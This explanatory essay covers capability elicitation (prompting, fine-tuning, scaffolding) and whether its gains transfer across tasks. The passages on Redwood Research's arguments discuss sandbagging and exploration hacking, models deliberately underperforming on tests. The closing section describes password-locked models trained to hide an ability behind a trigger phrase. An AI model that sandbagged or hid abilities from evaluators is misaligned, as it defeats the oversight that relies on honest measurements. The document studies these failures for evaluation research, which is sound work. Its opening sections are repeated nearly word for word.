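# Scaffolding, fine-tuning and prompt engineering as elicitation methods, and whether their gains generalise across tasks

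## What elicitation is, and what it means for a gain to generalise

Elicitation means getting a trained language model to show an ability it already has. People can do this by changing the text they give the model (prompt engineering), its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts (fine-tuning), or the program around it that supplies tools, memory and control flow (scaffolding). Companies use elicitation to make better products. Safety evaluators use it to find out what a model could do, since a careless test gives a score that is too low. When a method has worked on one set of tasks, both groups need to know whether it will also improve results on the next set or whether the work must be repeated.

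### Why a score depends on how one asks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages in building a language model. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous quantity of data to produce a base model, which continues text plausibly. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In post-training, developers refine the base model for use through supervised fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones). This sets the model's default behaviour, including how long it works at an answer, what format it uses and when it refuses. No single default suits every task, so some abilities don't show until someone asks in the right way.

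Researchers can test a model's grammar, for example, by measuring the probabilities it assigns to sentences or by asking it about the sentences in words. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the two methods. For Google's pretrained Gemma 3 models, in the best-resourced languages, accuracy was higher with probabilities than with questions, by 0.473 at one billion parameters and by 0.070 at 27 billion. Someone who only questioned the smaller model would have badly underestimated its grammar. On this test, the problem nearly disappears as models grow.

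### One bug, three methods

Suppose a date library returns the wrong weekday for any date before 1970. A user pastes the bug report and one source file into a chat window and asks for a fix. The model writes a plausible patch, but the patch fails because the bug is in a file the user did not paste.

A prompt engineer changes only the text of the prompt, not the model or the chat window. In the new prompt, the engineer asks for the likely cause, then a small test that reproduces the fault, then the patch in a fixed format, and may include two worked examples of other bugs. The model still cannot open the missing file, though a better prompt may lead it to request the file.

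Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, an engineer collects worked solutions to other bugs and trains the model to imitate them. The model then looks for a bug's cause and writes a test without being told to. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts to fix many bugs, a program runs the repository's own tests on each patch, and training strengthens whatever led to patches that pass, so no written solutions are needed.

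With a scaffold, the model can search the repository, open files and run tests. The scaffold returns error messages to the model, keeps notes, and starts again when a patch fails. The model can now find the other file, with the same weights as before. Many papers from 2026 call this surrounding program a harness and count the prompts as part of it. For example, *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to cover prompts, tools, memory, skills and control flow.

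This overlap makes it hard to separate the sources of published gains. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scored about 33% with a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public code repositories. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Leading scaffolds on that benchmark often had separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying, and they typically also gave the model more tools or more inference compute (computation spent while the model answers). The two scores don't show how much each of these contributed to the 29-point difference.

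Fine-tuning also makes it unclear whether "elicitation" is the right word. *Foundational Challenges* states that when a method supplies the model with examples, it may have revealed an ability or created one, and the score looks the same either way.

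## What elicitation is, and what it means for a gain to generalise

Elicitation means getting a trained language model to show an ability it already has. People can do this by changing the text they give the model (prompt engineering), the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts (fine-tuning), or the program around the model that supplies tools, memory and a control flow (scaffolding). Companies use elicitation to make better products, while safety evaluators use it to find out what a model could do, which a careless test underestimates. Once a method has worked on one set of tasks, both groups need to know whether the improvement will also appear on the next set or whether they will have to do the work again.

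### Why a score depends on how one asks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages in building a language model. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous quantity of data to produce a base model, which continues text plausibly. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. In post-training, developers refine the base model for use through supervised fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones). This sets the model's default behaviour, including how long it works on an answer, what format it uses and when it refuses. No single default suits every task, so some abilities don't appear until someone asks in the right way.

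For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by reading off the probabilities it assigns to sentences, or by asking it about the sentences in words. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the two methods. For pretrained models in Google's Gemma 3 family, in the best-resourced languages, accuracy was higher with probabilities than with questions, by 0.473 at one billion parameters and by 0.070 at 27 billion. Questioning alone would have badly underrated the smallest model's grammar, but on this test the problem nearly disappears as models grow.

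### One bug, three methods

Suppose a date library returns the wrong weekday for any date before 1970. A user pastes the bug report and one source file into a chat window and asks for a fix. The model writes a plausible patch, but it fails because the bug is in a file the user did not paste.

A prompt engineer changes only the text of the prompt and leaves the model and the chat window as they are. In the new prompt, the engineer asks for the likely cause, then a small test that reproduces the fault, then the patch in a fixed format, and may include two worked examples of other bugs. The model still cannot open the missing file, but with a better prompt it may at least ask for it.

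Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, an engineer collects worked solutions to other bugs and trains the model to imitate them. The model then looks for a bug's cause and writes a test without being asked. In reinforcement learning, the model tries to fix many bugs without written solutions to imitate, a program runs the repository's own tests on each patch, and training strengthens whatever led to patches that pass.

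With a scaffold, the model can search the repository, open files and run tests. The scaffold returns error messages to the model, keeps notes, and starts again when a patch fails. The model can now find the other file, even though its weights haven't changed. Many papers from 2026 call this surrounding program a harness and count the prompts as part of it. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the word to cover prompts, tools, memory, skills and control flow.

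The overlap makes published scores hard to break down by method. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored about 33% with a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public code repositories. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Leading scaffolds on that benchmark often had separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying, and typically also gave the model more tools or more inference compute (computation spent while the model answers). We can't work out from the two scores how much each of these contributed to the 29-point difference.

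Fine-tuning on examples may reveal an ability the model already had or create a new one, and only the first is elicitation in the strict sense. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that evaluators often cannot tell which has happened. Codex is a clear case of a new ability. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) produced it by training OpenAI's GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems, while GPT-3 solved none. Starting from a pretrained GPT model gave no better final result than starting from scratch, so the skill evidently came from the new data. Password-locked models are a clear case of an existing ability, because researchers train them to show it only when the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation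 With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that a small number of good demonstrations often brings the ability back. Most real fine-tuning falls somewhere between these cases. The distinction may not matter much to someone worried about misuse, since an ability that outsiders can quickly add is about as worrying as one the model already had.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score that better elicitation would give. The gap is defined only for a given budget of time and model access, because an afternoon of rewriting prompts and three months of engineering with access to the weights will reach different scores.

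The gap has not closed with newer models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five recent models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. On the harder of the two levels tested, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may account for part of the difference. Even a 14-point difference is large enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

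A score reported without its elicitation method therefore describes little more than a test configuration, as *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues. Its audit of the academic literature on language models found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models (models that can write out long intermediate steps before answering) disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, which is about the most basic setting there is.

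Underestimating a model is a nuisance for someone choosing a chatbot, but it is the central problem for someone judging what the model could do for other users, who may be more skilled or more patient than the tester. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns of underestimating what skilled or malicious users could accomplish, and compares the improvement from elicitation to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Some developers acknowledge this problem in their published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy that says elicitation resources should be extrapolated to those of the people the developer fears. The assessors gave that policy 75% on this criterion and criticised it for not specifying those resources.

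Every score that a tester obtains honestly is a lower bound on how well the model can do. Yet Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve. To get from a lower bound to an upper bound, the tester has to argue that further effort would add little. If elicitation gains carry over between tasks, careful work on a few tasks supports that argument for many; otherwise, the tester has to repeat the work on every task that matters. The AI Security Institute calls current methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks".

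### Development sets, held-out sets and four kinds of transfer

People tune a prompt or a scaffold by running it on tasks, reading the failures, changing something and running the tasks again. Those tasks are called the development set, or the search set in automated search. A held-out set contains only tasks that nobody used in tuning.

Scores on the development set overstate how well a method works for two reasons. The engineer may have fitted a fix to those particular tasks. Even an engineer who avoids this will usually try twenty variants and keep the one with the highest score, which selects partly for luck. Testing on fresh tasks removes the effect of luck, but it removes the effect of fitting only if the fresh tasks differ from the development tasks in whatever the engineer fitted.

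Ding and colleagues found an example in LiveMath, a multiple-choice benchmark of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search-set questions, one option was the same statement, that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven, and it was the right answer every time. Automated search built this pattern into the scaffolds. The held-out questions had the same pattern, so the gain seemed to transfer. But with the smallest model, the tuned scaffold correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that included that statement and only 22 of the 71 that did not.

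How different the held-out tasks should be depends on the claim. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) recommends fresh samples for a claim about one fixed kind of task, samples that reflect changes in the world for a claim that should survive such changes, new tasks for a claim about a whole domain, and new domains for a claim about a fully general agent. Of the 17 agent benchmarks it examined, 5 had or planned a suitable held-out set. Its cautionary example is STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. STeP's developers had hard-coded the way to a Reddit user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the web address. That method stops working if the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't help the agent on sites outside the benchmark.

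A gain can transfer to four sorts of place. With a scaffold tuned on fifty bug reports, they would be:

- New items of the same benchmark: other bug reports from the same collection.
- Another benchmark in the same domain: different repositories, perhaps a different programming language and a different scoring rule.
- Another domain: legal research, say, or booking travel.
- Another model: the same scaffold and the same bug reports, with a different model inside.

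One would expect gains to shrink as testing moves from new items to another benchmark to another domain, since each is further from the development set. *MemoHarness* (2026) took scaffolds that an automated search had tuned on single benchmarks and tested them on six others. It describes the result as "positive but selective transfer", strongest where the original tasks were long and depended on tools. A gain can also vanish on identical tasks when the model changes, because the new model may never make the mistake that the scaffold corrected. In all these cases, whether a gain carries over depends heavily on what kind of failure the method fixed.

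### Two measures of a transferred gain

The obvious measure is the share of the development-set gain that survives on new tasks:

retained share = gain on new tasks ÷ gain on development set

Gains on the development set and on new tasks are both measured in percentage points over the same untuned baseline. For example, if a scaffold adds 20 points on the development set and 8 on new tasks, its retained share is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%.

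That sounds poor, but it leaves out how much there was to gain. Perhaps a month of bespoke elicitation, tuned to the new tasks themselves, would have added only 10 points. So a second measure is useful:

bespoke share = gain carried over to new tasks ÷ gain from bespoke work on those tasks

Here the ratio is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, so the borrowed scaffold achieved most of the possible gain. The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction, as the table shows with a hypothetical prompt applied to a different set of new tasks.

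| Invented case | Development-set gain | Gain carried over | Bespoke gain on new tasks | Retained share | Bespoke share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 20 points | 8 points | 10 points | 40% | 80% |
| Prompt | 5 points | 5 points | 25 points | 100% | 20% |

The prompt generalises perfectly as measured by the retained share, but an evaluator who relied on it would still understate the model's performance by 20 points, compared with 2 for the scaffold. The bespoke share is therefore the better measure for judging risk. It also takes more work, because someone has to do the bespoke elicitation to find out whether it was necessary, and score it on held-out items. Papers mostly report what is needed to calculate the retained share.

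The retained share has problems too. A lucky development score inflates its denominator, a very small denominator makes the ratio unstable, and a baseline that already scores 95% on a new benchmark leaves little room for any gain. The ratio can also be negative. Ding and colleagues excluded one benchmark whose held-out results were misleading, then compared search-set and held-out gains in 15 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. The retained share was under half in 8 of them, and in 4 the tuned scaffold did worse on held-out tasks than the one it replaced. The held-out tasks were new items from the same benchmark, so this comparison covers only the narrowest kind of generalisation.

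### pass@k, and gains that come from trying again

One more measure is necessary, because a scaffold that lets a model try ten times will raise its score even if it does nothing else. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Running exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy figure, so Chen and colleagues run a larger number n, count the c attempts that succeed, and compute for each task

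pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. The average over tasks is the benchmark's score.

Say a model attempts the date bug five times and two patches pass, so n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 2 there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of attempts, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain only failures. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A shortcut using the observed success rate of 0.4 gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, with estimates that are too low on average for k above 1. This is because the curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

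Repeated attempts can raise a model's score substantially. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, while further fine-tuning on correct standalone functions raised the one-attempt score only to 37.7%. But pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, and using that correct attempt in practice requires a way to identify it, such as a set of tests. The fine-tuned Codex produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of problems in a hundred attempts. When the researchers selected only the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, the figure was 44.5%.

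If a scaffold makes ten calls to the model, a fair test also gives the untuned baseline ten calls and combines its answers by majority vote or, where a checker exists, by pass@10. Ding and colleagues match compute this way, and attribute only those gains to the scaffold's design that the extra attempts cannot reproduce.

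## The theory: when a fix should carry over to other tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI models (formerly ARC Evals), gave the first detailed answer to this question in March 2024, in its guidelines for elicitation. Evaluators following them do some basic elicitation, observe how the model still fails, and treat each failure according to how easily further work would fix it. The aim is to estimate the score the model would reach with a moderate amount of extra effort, without putting in all of that effort.

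### METR's three kinds of failure

A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability. A bug fix, a little training data or some work on the scaffold removes it, and the same fix works for nearly any other set of tasks. In one of METR's examples, the agent's code accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions. In another, the agent submits its answer without checking it, although plenty of its token budget (the amount of text it may read and write) remains.

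A real failure has no obvious fix, and nobody can say in advance whether more effort would help. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a tricky technical concept, or struggle to use information from earlier in a long task.

A tradeoff is easy to fix for any one set of tasks, but the fix may hurt performance on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, or its browsing tool may misread certain websites, each of which needs its own code.

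The definition of a spurious failure therefore includes a prediction about transfer, which evaluators have to make before testing it. METR gives some signs that a failure caused by a model's habits is spurious: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject can spot and correct the mistake, GPT-4 could be trained to detect it accurately, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. If an agent's estimates of how much budget a plan will use are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, METR counts that as a real failure, because no single correction would fix it. A failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if the knowledge could go into every prompt, like today's date or an explanation of the tools, but real if the model lacks a hint that only one task needs.

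Evaluators then work through the development set, fixing spurious failures and training the model or improving the scaffold to reduce the others. They stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. At this stage they may also choose to patch a particular kind of failure, which means correcting it by hand wherever it occurs, including on the test set. On the test set they repair only spurious failures and the kinds they had already chosen to patch. They can rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success.

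These decisions can change a score greatly. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 test tasks. Of its 60 failures, 15 are crashes, 5 are refusals, 10 come from websites the evaluators had chosen to patch, and 30 are reasoning errors. If the evaluators count everything except the reasoning errors as solved, they report 70. METR therefore suggests that an outside reviewer read the transcripts and check the reason for each failure. A development score far above the test score is a sign of overfitting, in which case evaluators should ideally also test a less heavily tuned agent.

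When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the three categories are natural ones or behave as expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Its own examples show that a failure can be hard to categorise. A reminder to check its work fixes an agent that submits too early, but on tasks with a tight budget the same reminder could make an agent keep checking until the budget runs out. Whether the early submission is spurious or a tradeoff then depends on which tasks come next, although the label was meant to be a way of predicting whether the fix would carry over to them.

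### Does the fix reveal an ability or add one?

When METR classes a failure as spurious, it assumes that the model already has the ability and something trivial is in the way. If so, removing the obstacle should help wherever the ability is useful. A fix that adds something the model lacked should help only on tasks where the addition applies. To use this idea, we need a way to tell these two kinds of fix apart, and researchers have proposed several.

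**Counting information.** A page of text can't teach anyone arithmetic from nothing. If a one-page prompt makes a model good at arithmetic problems, most of the skill must have been in the model already. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this intuition into a definition. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity of the task is

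C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights, all in compressed form, so prompting and fine-tuning can both be measured in bits. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which counts the bits in descriptions of machine-learning methods to estimate overfitting, allows one bit per character of English. At that rate, 4,358 bits would encode about 700 words.

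Higher scores can require much larger programs. The smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, needed programs of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff for calling an adaptation superficial, and decline to choose one. Their measurements are upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist. A large measurement may therefore reflect only a poor search, which makes small measurements more informative.

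Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss on the correct answer, which is the number of bits needed to encode that answer using the model's predictions. After training, they measure the average loss on fresh examples. The excess description length, or EDL, is

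EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on fresh examples)

If the losses on four examples are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits and the final loss is 2 bits, the EDL is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. When fine-tuning draws out an existing ability, the theory predicts that total EDL will be small and that EDL per example will fall as the data grows. When fine-tuning teaches a new ability, EDL per example may rise at first, because the model can't generalise until it has seen enough of the parts. Learning an answer format can obscure this pattern, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

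The companion experiments, in *Bits That Count*, support the distinction. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes a single example was enough. (*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trained parameters instead.) Donoway and colleagues also report that first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication, cut the information it needed on a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

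A fine-tune that teaches one fact is a hard case for any such count. Suppose the fact is the name of a finance director appointed after the model's training ended. The model cannot have known the name, yet learning it takes perhaps 20 bits. Averaging over a broad test makes the new fact even harder to detect. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule which saves Δ bits on a share π of inputs improves the average by only about πΔ, so saving 20 bits on one question in a thousand improves it by 0.02 bits per question. The LiveMath shortcut, picking the option about a stronger result, also fits in one sentence. A low count suggests elicitation only if the task is too varied for a few facts or tricks to solve it.

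A model that solves a problem unaided once in fifty attempts seems to have the ability already, though unreliably. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it has any chance of solving, given unlimited attempts and a fixed number of interaction steps per attempt. Training that adds a problem to this set expands capability, while training that only makes the model solve problems already in the set more often improves efficiency.

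This test is too easy to pass if the model gets unlimited attempts. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that language models give some probability to a vast range of texts, including correct answers they would never produce in practice. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can reach with a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits capability when it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creates capability when it extends the set.

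Their mathematics shows how much elicitation alone can do. Developers often use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀ is the original probability of an answer y to a prompt x, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best new distribution is

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

Suppose the correct answer has a starting probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies the odds of the correct answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 60%. A benchmark would show a large gain, though the model could already produce that answer. If the starting probability is one in a million, the same formula raises it only to about 0.015%. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) derives a related limit, that reinforcement learning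 finds near-optimal answers efficiently only if the base model already covers them reasonably well. Otherwise, the amount of search required grows exponentially with the maximum reward divided by β.

Comparisons over a limited number of attempts can also be ambiguous. *KARL* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning and found that the best of two attempts by the trained model beat the best of sixteen by the base model. The paper presents this as evidence that the model learned something beyond what the base model already knew. But a base model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails sixteen times in a row about 85% of the time, so training that made rare successes more frequent could also explain the result.

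Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts a correct answer to at least one paraphrase of a question as a sign of latent knowledge. On a question with four options, someone guessing independently on eight paraphrases would pass that test 90% of the time.

Tasks with many steps are harder to classify. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. A scaffold that can check and retry each step would complete the task nearly every time, without teaching the model any of the steps. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether a base model can perform the individual operations from whether it ever reaches a full solution. In its synthetic experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers helped only models that already reached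 some full solutions. Training models to combine the operations enabled them to reach some, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

Li and Liu disagree with METR about whether the baseline should include tools. Without a search tool, a model would almost never fix the date bug, however often it tried. Li and Liu count using tools or new information to reach new behaviour as creation, while METR expects evaluators to provide suitable tools as part of basic elicitation. METR's baseline seems better for judging risk, since outsiders will have tools too. But a scaffold that contained the finished patch would also supply information the model lacked, and a test of unaided success would not distinguish it from the search tool. Telling them apart requires testing the model on another bug, where the search tool would still help but the patch would not.

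**Looking for gains on other tasks.** One possible criterion is whether a gain transfers to other tasks. It classifies the finished patch and the finance director correctly, since learning one name does not help with other companies. It fails when fine-tuning teaches a broad skill. A model that learns multiplication from scratch may improve at physics problems and tax returns, even though the ability is new. It also fails if a model withholds an ability on only one topic, because removing that obstacle reveals an ability the model already had without improving its performance elsewhere.

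If we call a gain elicitation only when it transfers, then elicitation gains transfer by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. To test whether they do, researchers have to identify elicitation in some other way, such as by how much information the fix supplies or whether the model ever succeeds unaided, and measure transfer separately.

### When a safety argument needs transfer

Redwood Research divides elicitation by what a developer wants to set an upper bound on. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most a person could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold for it. A red team, a group playing the adversary, tries to get at least as much. The argument depends on how the team's labour and skill compare with the adversary's. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and can read the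 same published methods. If the methods improve, the developer can repeat the test, provided nobody has stolen the model. This argument doesn't require gains to carry over between tasks, because the team can work on each dangerous task separately.

Developers use generalization-bounding elicitation to estimate what a model might do if something in real use triggers behaviour that the evaluation did not. For instance, the model might sandbag, meaning that it deliberately does badly on a test. Here developers do rely on transfer from the situations where elicitation was done to those where the model will be used.

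One option is to prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply even with dangerous requests. To rely on it, a developer has to defend three premises:

- The developer has listed the plausible reasons for underperformance, such as sandbagging, reluctance to do harm, or imitating what a human would write instead of finding the best answer.
- Helpful-only training has removed most of them.
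- The remaining ones are unlikely.

Training can remove a habit only if the habit appears during training. Reluctance to do harm probably will appear, as long as the developer includes some dangerous tasks. A model that sandbags only on the few most consequential tests may never do so in training. Redwood Research responds that if such a model sandbags on a few tasks, its scores there will look oddly low, and if it sandbags on many, ordinary training will probably remove the habit. But people can notice an odd score only if they know what to expect, and nobody knows what to expect for an unusual skill, such as a model's ability to manipulate its own internals to fool a detector. Redwood judged the models available at the time of its post incapable of targeted sandbagging, which would make prompting sufficient. Developers have to make that judgement again for each new generation of models.

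The alternative is capability-specific fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on the kind of dangerous task in question and measures its performance on a test set. This method also has three premises: whatever limits the model's performance on the test set must also limit it on the training set, the training signal must penalise that factor, and training must remove what the signal penalises.

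The first premise is the one about transfer, and a developer may have too few tasks to support it. If ten dangerous tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing, a model might sandbag on only one, such as colluding with other models, and that one may be in the test set. Choosing the training tasks more carefully involves a trade-off. If they closely resemble the test tasks, the gain is more likely to transfer, but fine-tuning may teach the model an ability it didn't have before. Even GPT-2 could probably learn to misbehave whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. If the training tasks differ from the test tasks, fine-tuning is less likely to teach the ability, but the model may be sandbagging only on the test tasks.

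Human demonstrations are not always the best training signal. AI agents on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, called the scoring function about eight times as often as human participants did, so a model that learned to copy the humans might do worse. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it can't reward a strategy the model never tries. A model could avoid good strategies on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood Research suggests that people could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try.

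Redwood Research's argument about whether training removes what it penalises resembles the information count. The evaluation and real use may differ only in a few cues, so a few examples may be enough to make the model behave in one as it does in the other. However, demonstrations are expensive, and a developer may have only a handful. Models may also recognise text that they did not write, and so imitate good demonstrations in training but still write poor answers of their own. And some abilities, such as learning from a month of experience within one task, might emerge from shorter-term learning even if no training procedure could draw them out directly.

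Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and proposes stress tests on models built to underperform, such as password-locked models. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind. Such tests can check only whether elicitation recovers an ability that researchers already know the model has, and a model that underperforms for natural reasons may respond differently.

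### What each view predicts

On METR's view, whether a fix carries over should depend more on the kind of failure it corrects than on how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Fixing truncated instructions should help with both coding and legal research. A fix for a tradeoff should sometimes lower scores outside the development set. If fixes for failures that evaluators had labelled spurious lowered scores there just as often, that would be evidence against the categories.

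Counting information leads one to expect more overfitting from long prompts and elaborate scaffolds. There are only 2ᵇ different edits of b bits. If the tuner chooses among them using n randomly drawn development tasks, a standard statistical bound says that, with 95% probability, the chosen edit's score overstates its true score by no more than

√((b · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

For 1,000 tasks and a 100-bit edit, which is about 100 characters of English, the limit is 19 percentage points. For a 4,358-bit edit it exceeds 100 points, so it rules nothing out. These are worst cases and apply only to fresh tasks from the same source, but they show how quickly the room for fitting grows as edits get longer. On the same view, if a model already has an ability, a new short prompt or a few examples should bring it out even when the old prompt fails to transfer.

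If elicitation mainly makes rare successes common, gains should be largest on tasks that the untuned model sometimes solves. Pass@1 should rise much more than pass@k for large k, and tasks that the model never solves in many attempts should mostly stay unsolved. Pass@k results for optimised scaffolds can test these predictions. A scaffold that supplies tools or checks intermediate steps could break the pattern, since it changes what the model can solve.

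Redwood Research's premises imply that fine-tuning transfers when the same cause holds the model back on both tasks, even if their subjects look different. Training on one subject should remove a habit of refusing or giving short answers across many others, but a model that withholds an ability on a single topic may keep withholding it after training on all the others. Researchers can check this most directly on models in which they hid an ability themselves, because they know the cause and the score that full elicitation should recover.

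## Experiments on models with a deliberately hidden ability

When researchers hide a model's ability themselves, they know what score the model can reach, so they can measure how close an elicitation method gets to that score. They can also hide the model's ability in several subjects, train it on one of them, and test whether performance returns in the others.

### How to lock a model

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* established the design for these experiments in 2024. The researchers trained a capable model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For coding, they locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and had it imitate Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters.

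In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, the default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at the beginning and end of the prompt. A wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", appeared in 80% of the training prompts with weak answers. This taught the model to respond to one particular phrase rather than to any odd remark.

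The experiments covered five tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, answering multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects from the MMLU benchmark, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and a toy task of applying simple functions one after another. The researchers tried to restore each model's performance without the password. For the four realistic tasks, they used different problems for locking, unlocking and testing, so a model could not recover its score by memorising answers.

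### Unlocking with and without demonstrations

Fine-tuning on one demonstration of a good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. MMLU needed a few hundred, probably because an MMLU answer is one letter out of four, which carries at most 2 bits of information, whereas a complete program shows much more about how the model should behave.

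The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their scores with the password, however many answers they were trained on. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* points out that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous weapons and cyber abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

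The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where an evaluator can recognise a correct answer but can't supply one. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This required grading 32,000 answers, on tasks where training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The method recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes, but only if the locked model was already right often enough. Pythia-1B is very bad at mathematics, so a model that imitated it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce, and the results on MATH were worse. Models that imitated random text produced almost no correct answers to reinforce. These results would be expected if reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes common. Training first on a few demonstrations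 of middling quality often led to high scores in fewer steps.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

To test transfer, the researchers locked a model in several subjects and then fine-tuned it on 512 demonstrations from only one. They divided MATH into algebra, geometry and numbers, and separately into levels of difficulty. They divided MMLU into science and engineering, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else. They also locked one model in both coding and mathematics. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 512 demonstrations drawn from all the subjects together, which roughly approximates the gains from fine-tuning tailored to each subject.

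On MATH, fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject worked as well as fine-tuning on demonstrations from all of them. Unlocking also transferred between coding and mathematics, and between subjects in MMLU, though on MMLU the size of the effect depended on the training subject. Transfer to subjects left out of the fine-tuning was strong even with few demonstrations (4 for MATH and for the coding and mathematics model, 16 for MMLU).

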